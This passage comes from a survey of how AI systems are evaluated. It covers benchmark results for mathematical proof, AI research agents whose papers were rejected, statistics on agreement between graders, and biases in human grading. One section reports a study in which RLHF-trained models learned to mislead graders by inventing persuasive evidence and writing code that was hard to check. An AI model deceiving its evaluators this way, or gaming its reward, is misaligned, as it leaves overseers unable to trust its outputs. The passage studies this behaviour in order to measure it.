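A third batch followed in October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reproduces the results that *First Proof*'s organisers gave for individual systems. Two or three referees again graded each submission from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. ProofCouncil, a university harness that had also taken part in June, solved nine of the ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, MerLean four, and Siege three. Humanize, which uses an open-weight model, solved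 none.

Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the problems and got zero for each. It was right on three of the five it attempted. A user who has to check every proof might prefer a system that declines problems it is unlikely to solve, but declining earns no credit when only correct answers are counted.

Ten problems are too few to rank the best systems with much confidence. Seven correct answers out of ten give a 95 per cent Wilson interval of 40 to 89 per cent, and nine out of ten give 60 to 98 per cent. The results also don't show how much systems improved between June and October, because the problems differed.

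Both machine-learning papers scored low on a scale from 1 to 6. The one on personas received a 2 ("reject") and the one on tables received a 1 ("strong reject"). David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, objected that after trying a few signals without success, the agent concluded that no signal of that type could work.

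The agents started well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed most technical faults themselves and proposed hypotheses much like the original authors' first ideas. But they tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and soon gave up on the more ambitious hypotheses. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

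Kirgis and colleagues also gave the question about tables to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent did find a dataset containing a real change, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. They saw most of the same weaknesses, including experiments too small to support a conclusion and no original contribution.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on the same questions with their own methods. Either fact could have made them harsher. Some members of the core team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit and the automated reviewers found many of the same faults as the human reviewers.

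The sample of only two papers is a more serious limitation. Both were rejected, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0 to 66 per cent on the Wilson interval. The results are useful mainly for their detail about how the agents failed.

The two tests differ in too many ways to show that current systems can do new mathematics but not new machine-learning research. They used different systems and set different kinds of task. *First Proof* gave its systems a precise statement to prove or a precise question to answer, whereas the machine-learning agents had to decide what would count as an answer and which experiments could provide it. The grading differed too, since the mathematicians judged whether a proof was correct and the machine-learning researchers judged whether a paper deserved publication.

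### The missing comparison with familiar problems

Of these tests, only the older ones used both familiar and unfamiliar prompts:

| Test | Why the prompts count as unfamiliar | Graders | Answers graded | Familiar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Bans on common nouns | 393 people recruited online | 5,040, a third of them by people | The same prompts without bans |
| Kirk and colleagues, human check | No news articles in fine-tuning | Two people per answer | 100 | Reddit posts |
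| Abouzaid and colleagues, second batch | Unpublished proofs | 30 mathematicians | 39 | None |
| *First Proof*, third batch | Solutions withheld until after grading | Two or three referees per answer | At most 45 | None |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Unpublished findings | An author of each original paper | 2 | None |

GPT-6 Astra's seven correct proofs don't give a generalisation gap because there are no results on familiar problems of equal difficulty to compare them with. Other recent work doesn't measure this gap with human graders either. *GDPval* used expert graders but tested common professional tasks, while LENS compared different groups of prompts but used GPT-4o as the judge.

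Human performance can't serve as a baseline for *First Proof* as it did for Collins and colleagues, because the organisers accepted only problems that a mathematician had already solved. People therefore have a perfect score by design. A fair baseline would need other mathematicians to try the same problems within a time limit.

The choice of problems also affects the scores. Before the second batch, contributors tried their problems on several models, including versions of ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers wanted problems that no standard approach would solve, and dropped two whose answers followed quickly from published results. The models solved none of the remaining ten. This makes the set a little like a collection of adversarial prompts, so a low score on it might be weak evidence of how models do on unpublished problems in general.

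An unpublished problem may still closely resemble a published one. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands to the second batch. He had worked on the original conjecture for about four years before publishing a proof, and he changed the problem so that nobody could apply the published result directly. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. Several of the solutions reused his wording, sometimes line by line, and his labels, without citing him.

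Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the systems did best on problems that resembled published results. This is the closest the recent tests come to evidence of a generalisation gap, but the study had only ten problems and did not measure how close each one was to the literature. Not every success depended on a close precedent, since one system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees.

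The time people needed to solve a problem is a poor guide to how hard it was for the systems. The problem about random processes had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. The metric geometry problem, on which every system failed, had taken Larry Guth about two weeks at roughly a third of his working time. Matching familiar and unfamiliar problems by the hours people spent on them would therefore not guarantee that they were equally hard for a model.

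A future batch could estimate the gap. Each contributor could supply two unpublished problems from the same field, one with a close relative in the literature, like Schwartz's, and one without. Other experts would judge how hard each was and search for published relatives that the contributor had missed. The same referees would then grade the answers to both without knowing which was which. Measuring anything but a very large gap would take many more than ten pairs, and they would be hard to find because mathematicians produce few suitable problems in a year.

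The machine-learning test could use the same design. Its authors could give agents both a modest extension of published work and an open question, with the same budget for each. Other specialists could grade the results alongside papers by people, with all names removed. These specialists would lack the original authors' detailed knowledge of the question, so both groups should grade a few of the same papers to show how much that knowledge affects the grades.

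## How far graders agree with one another

Two graders often give the same answer different grades, even if both are competent and careful. Testers measure how often this happens by having several graders judge some of the same answers. The result indicates how reliable the grades are, though graders can also agree on a wrong grade.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers to which two graders give the same grade. It can be high merely because one grade is much more common than the others. Suppose two graders each pass 90 per cent of a model's answers and agree on 85 per cent. If they had graded at random in those proportions, they would both have passed 81 per cent of the answers (0.9 × 0.9) and both failed 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1), so chance alone would give 82 per cent agreement.

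Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders do better than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In the example, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. This low value reflects real disagreement about which answers are bad. Each grader failed 10 per cent of the answers, but they both failed only 2.5 per cent, so when one grader failed an answer, the other passed it three times out of four. A firm couldn't rely on either grader to find its model's bad answers.

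In a more extreme case, from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts who checked a language model's annotations agreed 92.6 per cent of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067 because they marked nearly everything as correct. The paper also reports a PABAK of 0.853. PABAK is a version of kappa that assumes chance agreement is always 50 per cent when there are two possible grades. This makes it per cent agreement on a different scale (2 × 0.926 − 1 is about 0.85), so it can't show whether the experts agreed about the few errors.

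Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. Weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 1 and 5, and Fleiss's kappa covers more than two graders. Krippendorff's alpha does both, and it also works when each grader has seen only some of the answers:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For numerical grades, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference, so it is 1 for grades of 4 and 5, and 16 for grades of 1 and 5. If the squared difference averages 0.6 between two grades of the same answer and 1.5 between two grades picked at random from the whole test, alpha is 1 − 0.6/1.5 = 0.6.

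### Why a panel looks more reliable than one grader

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_strictness + V_rest)

V_answers is the variance due to differences between the answers, V_strictness is the variance due to differences in graders' strictness, and V_rest is the variance due to everything else, such as lapses of attention. If these are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the ICC is 0.4, and the other 60% of the variation in the grades is not due to differences between the answers.

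If ten graders judge every answer and the testers average their grades, the variance from strictness and from everything else shrinks to a tenth, from 0.6 to 0.06. The ICC of the average is then 0.4 / 0.46, or 0.87. In general, if one grader has a reliability of r, the average of k graders has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging scores does not make the individual graders more reliable. A firm that reads "reliability 0.87" in a report and hires one such grader will get a reliability of 0.4, so reports should state whether the figure is for one grader or for the panel. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ between graders. If all ten mistake fluent writing for correct advice, the average score will contain the same error.

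Some researchers leave strictness out of the formula, which raises the single grader's ICC in this example to 0.44. This version suits a robustness test in which every grader sees both sets of prompts, because a grader who is always half a point too strict lowers both averages equally and leaves the generalisation gap unchanged.

### Agreement in published tests

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports some of the lowest agreement figures. Contractors picked either the most cheerful of four continuations of a book passage or the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. Two people choosing at random would agree 25 per cent of the time. According to the main text, the researchers agreed with the contractors 38 per cent of the time on continuations and 46 per cent on summaries. A table in the appendix instead gives these figures for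 agreement between two contractors, and gives 44 and 38 per cent for agreement between a researcher and a contractor. In both versions, the researchers agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6 per cent agreement among the contractors who trained InstructGPT and 77.3 per cent among the second group of graders. The higher figure is a little surprising, since the second group had not gone through the screening.

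*LIMA* reports agreement of 82 per cent between crowd workers, 81 per cent between a crowd worker and a researcher, and 78 per cent between researchers. Graders could declare a tie, and if only one of the two did, the pair got half a point. Scoring ties this way raises the agreement expected by chance. If graders call a tie with probability t and otherwise choose at random, they score (1 + t²) / 2 on average, which is 50 per cent without ties and 56 per cent if a third of the verdicts are ties.

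*IDEA* (2026) reports 84.2 per cent agreement between pairs of graders on 150 cases, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.71. Agreement rose to 91.4 per cent where one option was clearly better, and most of the disagreement was about borderline cases.

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five researchers in AI for chemistry graded 30 answers from ChatInvent, an assistant that the drug company AstraZeneca uses to design molecules and plan how to make them. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.63 on whether an answer was complete, but only 0.12 to 0.27 on its relevance, its clarity and whether the assistant had kept to its task. The overall kappa of 0.54 is misleadingly high because it was calculated by pooling all four criteria. When criteria are pooled, graders who merely know that one tends to get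 higher grades than another will seem to agree more. The average of the four separate kappas is only about 0.3.

| Test | What graders decided | Graders | Agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four texts | Two researchers | 61–62% | 25% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, appendix | Best of four texts | Two contractors | 38% and 46% | 25% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Better of two answers | Contractors | 72.6% and 77.3% | 50% without ties |
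| *LIMA* | Better of two answers, or a tie | Crowd workers and researchers | 78–82% | 50% or more |
| *IDEA* | Better option, or equal | Not stated | 84.2% | About 46%, from kappa |
| *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* | Correct or not | Three experts | 92.6% | About 92%, from kappa |

These agreement figures don't show which graders are more consistent. Graders are less likely to agree when choosing among four texts than between two. The answers also differ in how easy they are to tell apart. Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on texts from a single model, which were often about equally good, whereas the graders for *LIMA* compared answers from different models. *LIMA*'s figures also rest on only 50 comparisons, so each has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for how close the answers are in quality.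 Testers need to give two groups the same answers to find out which is more consistent.

### Why graders disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers because of inattention and poor quality. The usual way to catch careless graders is to mix in answers with known grades. Ziegler and colleagues' supplier, Scale AI, used examples on which several trusted graders had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. As training changed the model's writing, these examples began to look different from the real work. In a robustness test, the check answers should therefore look like the rest and come from both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution prompts.

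Removing graders who disagree with the trusted ones also raises agreement by design. If testers drop half their graders and report only how well the rest agree, readers can't tell how consistent an ordinary grader would be.

Unclear instructions produce a different pattern, in which each grader is fairly consistent but interprets the rubric differently. In Granqvist and colleagues' study, one expert judged that the assistant had fallen short of its task in 1 of the 30 answers and another judged that it had in 13, which the researchers attributed to how the experts interpreted the rubric. One way to measure the effect is to have graders grade, discuss their disagreements and grade again, as seven trained graders did for *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026). If agreement rises, the instructions were probably part of the problem. The second round should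 use new answers, because graders may otherwise remember what the group decided.

Even small changes to the instructions can affect the grades. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) asked crowd workers to rate how offensive a text was or to name the emotion in it (*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*). Each worker saw only one version of the instructions, and ten workers labelled each text under each version. The offensiveness ratings changed significantly when the researchers reversed the order of the labels, changed how many there were or how strongly they were worded, or asked for a confidence score. The emotion labels workers chose changed significantly when the researchers replaced the label names with synonyms, misspelled them, or added the sentence "Be careful with your answer". Changing a conjunction made no significant difference in either task.

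I trust the general finding more than the list. Asking workers to be careful affected the emotion labels but not the offensiveness ratings, and asking for a confidence score did the reverse, so neither effect was consistent across the two tasks. The statistical tests also treated the labels as independent, although each worker labelled 20 texts, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Both tasks are subjective, and instructions may matter less when graders check facts. It is still sensible to use exactly the same instructions and scale for familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts.

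Graders who lack the knowledge to judge an answer may agree less because they guess, or more because they all reward the most confident-sounding answer. Testers can check for missing knowledge by having a specialist grade a sample of the same answers.

Even careful graders who understand the task and the subject sometimes disagree. The researchers in Ziegler and colleagues' study wrote the grading instructions but still disagreed with one another on about 40 per cent of their choices. They explain that each summary tends to have a different fault, so a grader must decide, for example, whether an inaccuracy is worse than an omission. They suggest asking graders to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing the best one. Graders who rank the faults differently may still agree that each fault is real.

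It is hard to say how much of this disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of four-fifths of their contractors at a time. The models predicted those contractors' preferences 72.4 per cent of the time and the remaining fifth's 69.6 per cent of the time. The small difference suggests that the contractors mostly shared the tastes that a model could learn. But they had all worked for the same project, and a more varied group might share fewer tastes.

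### The same grader on another day

A grader may also disagree with her own earlier grades. Granqvist and colleagues gave their experts five of the questions twice. The experts gave exactly the same grade 82 per cent of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The average weighted kappa between different experts was 0.59. If the two kappas are comparable, much of the disagreement between experts comes from each expert's own inconsistency. But five questions are very few, and the experts may have remembered some of their first grades, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

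In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story, choosing from seven labels. When she repeated the work months later, she divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. With one reader and three texts, this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a grader's consistency can depend on which part of the task the testers check.

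Numerical grades can also drift. Ziegler and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that graders adjusted their standards as the model's writing changed during training. This is another reason to mix the two sets of prompts in a robustness test. Having graders regrade a few of the first day's answers on the last day would show whether their standards had changed.

### Graders who ask a chatbot

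Crowd workers earn more per hour if a chatbot does the work. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) describes a July 2023 study in which workers on Prolific, a platform for research studies, were asked to summarise scientific abstracts. About a third of them had used a language model, according to a program trained to recognise machine-written summaries.

More recent figures vary widely. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowd workers, 44 had noticed machine-written ones. That figure doesn't measure how many workers use language models, but the paper cites a 2025 study in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants said they used them for open-ended questions. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots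 infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 from another. Prolific funded that study and built the detector.

All these figures concern written responses, so they don't show how often graders let a chatbot choose the grade. The risk is still relevant because 58 of the 100 researchers had used crowd workers to evaluate model output. High agreement between graders doesn't rule out the problem, since two graders who copy from the same chatbot will also agree closely.

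In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people who saw a language model's suggested labels tended to adopt them, which made the model look more accurate when the researchers scored it against the resulting labels. Both graders in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) also started from labels a model had assigned, so the 70 to 80 per cent agreement in that study is hard to interpret.

The most common precautions in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey were warnings and attention checks. About a third of the researchers who took precautions disabled copying and pasting. In a second experiment for *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, with 720 workers, directly asking workers not to use language models and showing them the text as an image together cut estimated use from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. Only asking people to use their own words had no significant effect.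 However, workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries, and disabling copy and paste deprives researchers of a useful sign of chatbot use. Current chatbots can also read images, so showing text as an image is probably a weaker obstacle now than in 2023.

Programs that detect machine-written text are no help when the grader only clicks "pass" or "fail". Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose checking whether a person's grades contain anything that a chatbot's don't. The testers first have a language model grade the answers. They then take the answers to which it gave the same grade, and calculate

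score = agreement with another grader on the same answer − agreement with that grader on different answers

Suppose the language model passed 100 answers, and two honest graders each fail 20 of them, mostly the same ones. They agree on 90 per cent of the answers. If the testers compare one grader's verdict on one answer with the other's verdict on a different answer, the verdicts match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The score is the difference between the two rates, 0.22. A grader who copies the language model passes all 100 answers. She matches an honest grader 80 per cent of the time in both comparisons, so her score is zero.

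The method requires a language model that grades much like the one the cheats use. An honest grader who happens to notice only what the model detects would also score close to zero. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels with simulated cheats. They expect it to catch people who copy a chatbot's grades or click at random on some answers, but not those who combine a chatbot's grades with their own in more elaborate ways.

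### What disagreement does to the generalisation gap

If graders' errors are random and average zero, the gap stays correct on average but becomes less certain. In the farm-tenancy example, with three graders per letter, the standard error of the gap was 0.14. Suppose a single grade typically misses an answer's true quality by 0.9 points. With one grader per letter, the standard error would be 0.18, and with an unlimited number it would still be 0.12, because the letters themselves differ. Beyond two or three graders per letter, adding letters usually helps more than adding graders.

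Careless grading does more damage because it shrinks the gap. If a fifth of all grades are random clicks, a true gap of 0.6 becomes 0.48 on average. The model then looks more robust than it is, and adding more letters doesn't correct this.

If graders are less consistent on OOD prompts, they can create a gap in failure rates where none exists. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers are bad on both sets of prompts. Graders misjudge 5 per cent of the answers about bills, whether good or bad, and 20 per cent of those about farm tenancies. They will fail 14 per cent of the answers about bills and 26 per cent of those about farm tenancies. The 12-point gap comes entirely from grading errors, because there are many more good answers to fail by mistake than bad ones to pass.

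Testers could see this problem if they calculated percent agreement separately for each set. In this example, if the graders' errors are independent, they agree on about 90 per cent of the answers about bills and 68 per cent of those about farms. The figures in the table above can't show whether graders agree less on OOD prompts, because they don't separate familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones, and *LIMA* gives no agreement figure for its 20 OOD answers. Pooling the two sets can hide a problem, for the same reason that pooling criteria made the agreement among Granqvist and colleagues' experts look better than it was.

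Kappa can mislead in this comparison because it depends on how many answers are bad. Suppose 5 per cent of the answers to familiar prompts are bad and 30 per cent of the answers to OOD prompts are. If graders judge 90 per cent of answers correctly on both sets, percent agreement is 82 per cent on both, but kappa is 0.25 on the familiar set and 0.60 on the OOD set. Someone who looked only at kappa would conclude that the graders were much more reliable on the OOD prompts. Testers should publish percent agreement and the failure rate alongside kappa.

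Agreement statistics cannot detect leniency that all the graders share, such as giving every farm letter half a point too much because the subject seems difficult. To catch this, testers need to mix in some farm answers that a specialist has already assessed.

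## Mistakes that graders share

When one feature of an answer sways every grader, averaging their grades leaves the error in place. If every grade contains a shared error b, and individual errors have a standard deviation of s, the typical error of an average over k graders is

√(b² + s²/k)

Suppose fluent writing raises every grader's score for the farm-tenancy answers by 0.5 points, and graders' individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.9. The typical error in the average score is then 1.03 points with one grader, 0.72 with three and 0.51 with a hundred. Adding graders narrows the confidence interval but can't bring the typical error below 0.5, because the average still includes the half point that every grader added.

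With pass-or-fail votes, adding graders can make the result worse. If 65 per cent of graders would approve a particular wrong answer, a majority of nine independent graders approves it 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for a single grader.

### Training a model on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder to detect. Both of their tasks had known correct results, so they could count how often the graders were wrong.

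In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 graders, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but most people would need well over ten minutes to read all of it.

In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a given problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

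For each task, the graders judged the answers that a model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two different rewards. One was based on the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests. Graders in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests, and passing these two tests correlated with a grader's verdicts almost as strongly as another grader's verdicts did (0.59 and 0.63).

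| | Questions, reward from untimed judgements | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Graders' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that graders approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three experiments. The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase can't come from the later version failing on different questions. In the first experiment, graders ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

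Between 71 and 90 per cent of graders made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible graders don't explain the result. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since graders used the full three minutes on both versions' arguments and spent slightly longer on the later version's programs (558 seconds against 540). Wen and colleagues had removed candidates who did badly during practice or agreed blindly with the model, so an unscreened group might have made more mistakes.

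After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so graders depended on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four of a grader's tests, and the grader was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests.

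Wen and colleagues also trained versions that were rewarded only for being correct. These gave more correct answers, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The models therefore seem to have learned to persuade because of the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The models are now old and had only about 7 billion parameters, so these error rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. But the result is a reason to be cautious about comparisons like Kirk and colleagues', in which models trained with RLHF won more often than models trained only on examples. Graders may have preferred some of the RLHF models' answers because the mistakes in them were more persuasive.

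### Clinicians' preferences on newer models

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studied how clinicians judge 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. More than 700 clinicians compared pairs of answers to medical questions without knowing which models had written them. They also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness.

In the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, clinicians seldom preferred an answer they had rated as less accurate (2.1 per cent) or more harmful (4.0 per cent). However, the preferred answer was no more accurate than the other in 39.0 per cent of comparisons, and no safer in 46.0 per cent. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety, but these figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the 46.0 per cent are ties, and two equally safe answers would also tie.

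The results for long answers are more worrying. Among short answers, the models that clinicians preferred tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62, but among long answers the correlation was 0.01. About half the accuracy ratings for long answers were failures, twice the rate for short answers. Length may not be the cause, because harder cases may have produced longer answers and the models didn't all answer the same cases.

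The study also has no answer key, so an answer with an error the clinicians missed would have received a good accuracy rating, and the true failure rates may be higher. Elhassan and colleagues didn't compare models before and after RLHF, so their results can't show whether training on human approval makes current models more misleading.

### Length, formatting and tone

Length is fairly easy to study because testers can change it. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to do legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared the results in pairs. The better answer was nearly always longer. To separate quality from length, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker answer in 300 pairs so that it became the longer one. Twelve of the lawyers then judged these pairs again. They had picked the "excellent" answer 70.3 per cent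 of the time before the change, but picked it only 43.7 per cent of the time afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 11 to 41 points.

Yang and colleagues estimate the part played by length with two equations, where L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent answers' original lead. This assumes that the rewriting changed only length. A longer legal answer may well contain more useful analysis, so some of the lawyers may have had good reason to change their minds. Yang and colleagues are careful not to call the whole effect a bias.

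For formatting, the largest recent dataset comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models with this formula:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Each β is a model's overall strength. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the amount of bold text, and γ is that feature's estimated effect. Ranking models by β alone corrects for the measured features. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature, adjusted for the other features.

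| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Win rate between otherwise equal answers |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| More headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |

These effects are small for any one vote, but a model that always writes in the same style benefits in every vote. The full correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. It did not clearly bring the ranking closer to the results of independent tests of ability, perhaps because it also removes credit for real quality. Headings can make an answer easier to follow, and a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings together.

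In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people gave longer answers higher ratings whether they read or heard them, though the effect was about 40 per cent larger in text. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French website, attributes many such effects to ordinary human judgement rather than careless voting, so attention checks are unlikely to remove them.

There is less evidence about how a confident tone affects graders. Wen and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive. To test this directly, researchers could show graders confident and hesitant versions of the same wrong answer and compare how often they approve each.

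In a robustness test, a style that stays the same on both sets of prompts may raise both average scores equally and leave the generalisation gap unchanged. Style can distort the gap when it changes with the prompts. For example, if a model writes twice as much about farm tenancies as about bills, the extra length may hide a drop in quality. Testers can check for this by comparing the average length and formatting of the two sets of responses, and by calculating the gap with and without a correction for style.

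### Whether experts make fewer mistakes

People who call themselves experts don't necessarily do better. Participants in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* had to work out what "they" referred to in sentences with a known right answer. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in English were right 68.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.0 per cent for other crowd workers and 80.8 per cent for a group of local students with expertise in English. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform hadn't made clear what it meant by expertise. Interpreting a pronoun is also much simpler than grading an answer, so the result is mainly a reason not to choose graders by what they say about themselves.

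Graders' knowledge of the subject should matter more when polished writing hides an error. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a ruling. The examining committee thought that GPT-4.1's rulings could look professionally drafted to a non-expert. Yet the models' average accuracy on substance was below 40 per cent, and some rulings cited provisions that don't exist. The study reports no grades from non-experts, so the committee was guessing at how they would react. The *First Proof* mathematicians had a similar experience with proofs that skipped the hardest steps.

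Experts can share bad habits too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists tried out a system that answers questions about research papers, and most of them never checked whether its citations were accurate.

Graders may also share opinions about chatbots. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared answers from physicians and ChatGPT to real questions about medicines. Beginner, advanced and expert graders recognised the chatbot's answers as machine-written in 209 of 210 cases, possibly because its typical answer was 186 words long and the physicians' was 77. A dislike of chatbots could therefore lower the grades that graders at every level of expertise give to a chatbot's answers, even with the names removed.

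A better way to choose graders is to test candidates on answers already known to be right or wrong, including some from the out-of-distribution (OOD) set, and keep those who catch the errors, whatever their job titles.

### How fluent errors hide a drop in quality

Graders who miss more errors on out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts make the measured gap too small, by an amount that is easy to calculate. If a share q of the answers is correct, and graders pass a share a of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then

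pass rate = q × a + (1 − q) × f

Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions about bills correctly but only 70 per cent of questions about farm tenancies. Graders pass 95 per cent of the correct answers on both subjects. They know more about bills than about farm tenancies, so they pass 30 per cent of the wrong answers about bills and 65 per cent of the wrong answers about farm tenancies. The pass rates are 88.5 per cent for bills and 86 per cent for farm tenancies, so the testers would report a gap of 2.5 points when the true gap is 20.

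These numbers are invented, though Wen and colleagues measured values of f from 30 to 70 per cent. Even if graders passed 65 per cent of wrong answers on both subjects, the measured gap would be only 6 points.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Planted errors** let testers estimate f and correct the result. They mix in answers that they know to be wrong, and others they know to be right, and count how many of each the graders pass. Rearranging the formula gives

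q = (pass rate − f) / (a − f)

For the farm letters this is (0.86 − 0.65) / (0.95 − 0.65), which gives the true figure of 70 per cent. Testers need a separate estimate of f for each set of prompts. If they used the f of 0.30 from the letters about bills, they would conclude that 86 per cent of the farm answers were correct. They also need many planted errors, because with only 50, the uncertainty in f alone would give the corrected figure a margin of about 13 points either side.

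Errors inserted by hand may be easier to spot than the model's own. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap with an automatic detector, which was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code but did little better than chance on their own RLHF models. It is safer to plant wrong answers that the model itself gave and a specialist has identified.

**More time** might help graders avoid these mistakes, but neither Wen and colleagues' study nor *JudgmentBench* varied the time available, so they don't show how much it would help. The answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading questions came from several people working without a time limit, so careful readers can evidently find the right answers. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically spent less than two minutes on a comparison, which may have encouraged them to judge by length.

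Graders benefit from **sources to check against** only if they use them. Wen and colleagues' graders had the whole passage, and the model still misled some of them by quoting it selectively. The specialists who tested the research-paper system could have looked up its citations, but most didn't. Testers could require graders to mark the sentence in the source that supports each important claim, which would at least show whether they had looked.

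Splitting an answer into checkable claims should keep a good overall impression from hiding a factual error, but the closest evidence is discouraging. Yang and colleagues' lawyers favoured the better answer 66.9 per cent of the time in direct comparisons, but only 54.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, when they scored answers against a detailed rubric. The two answers got the same score on about three-quarters of the criteria. Adding graders wouldn't have helped if the rubric left out what made an answer better. This wasn't quite a fair test of splitting answers into claims, though, because many of the criteria weren't factual claims and the direct comparisons had partly rewarded length. And by rating accuracy and harm separately, Elhassan and colleagues found failures that a simple preference vote would have missed.

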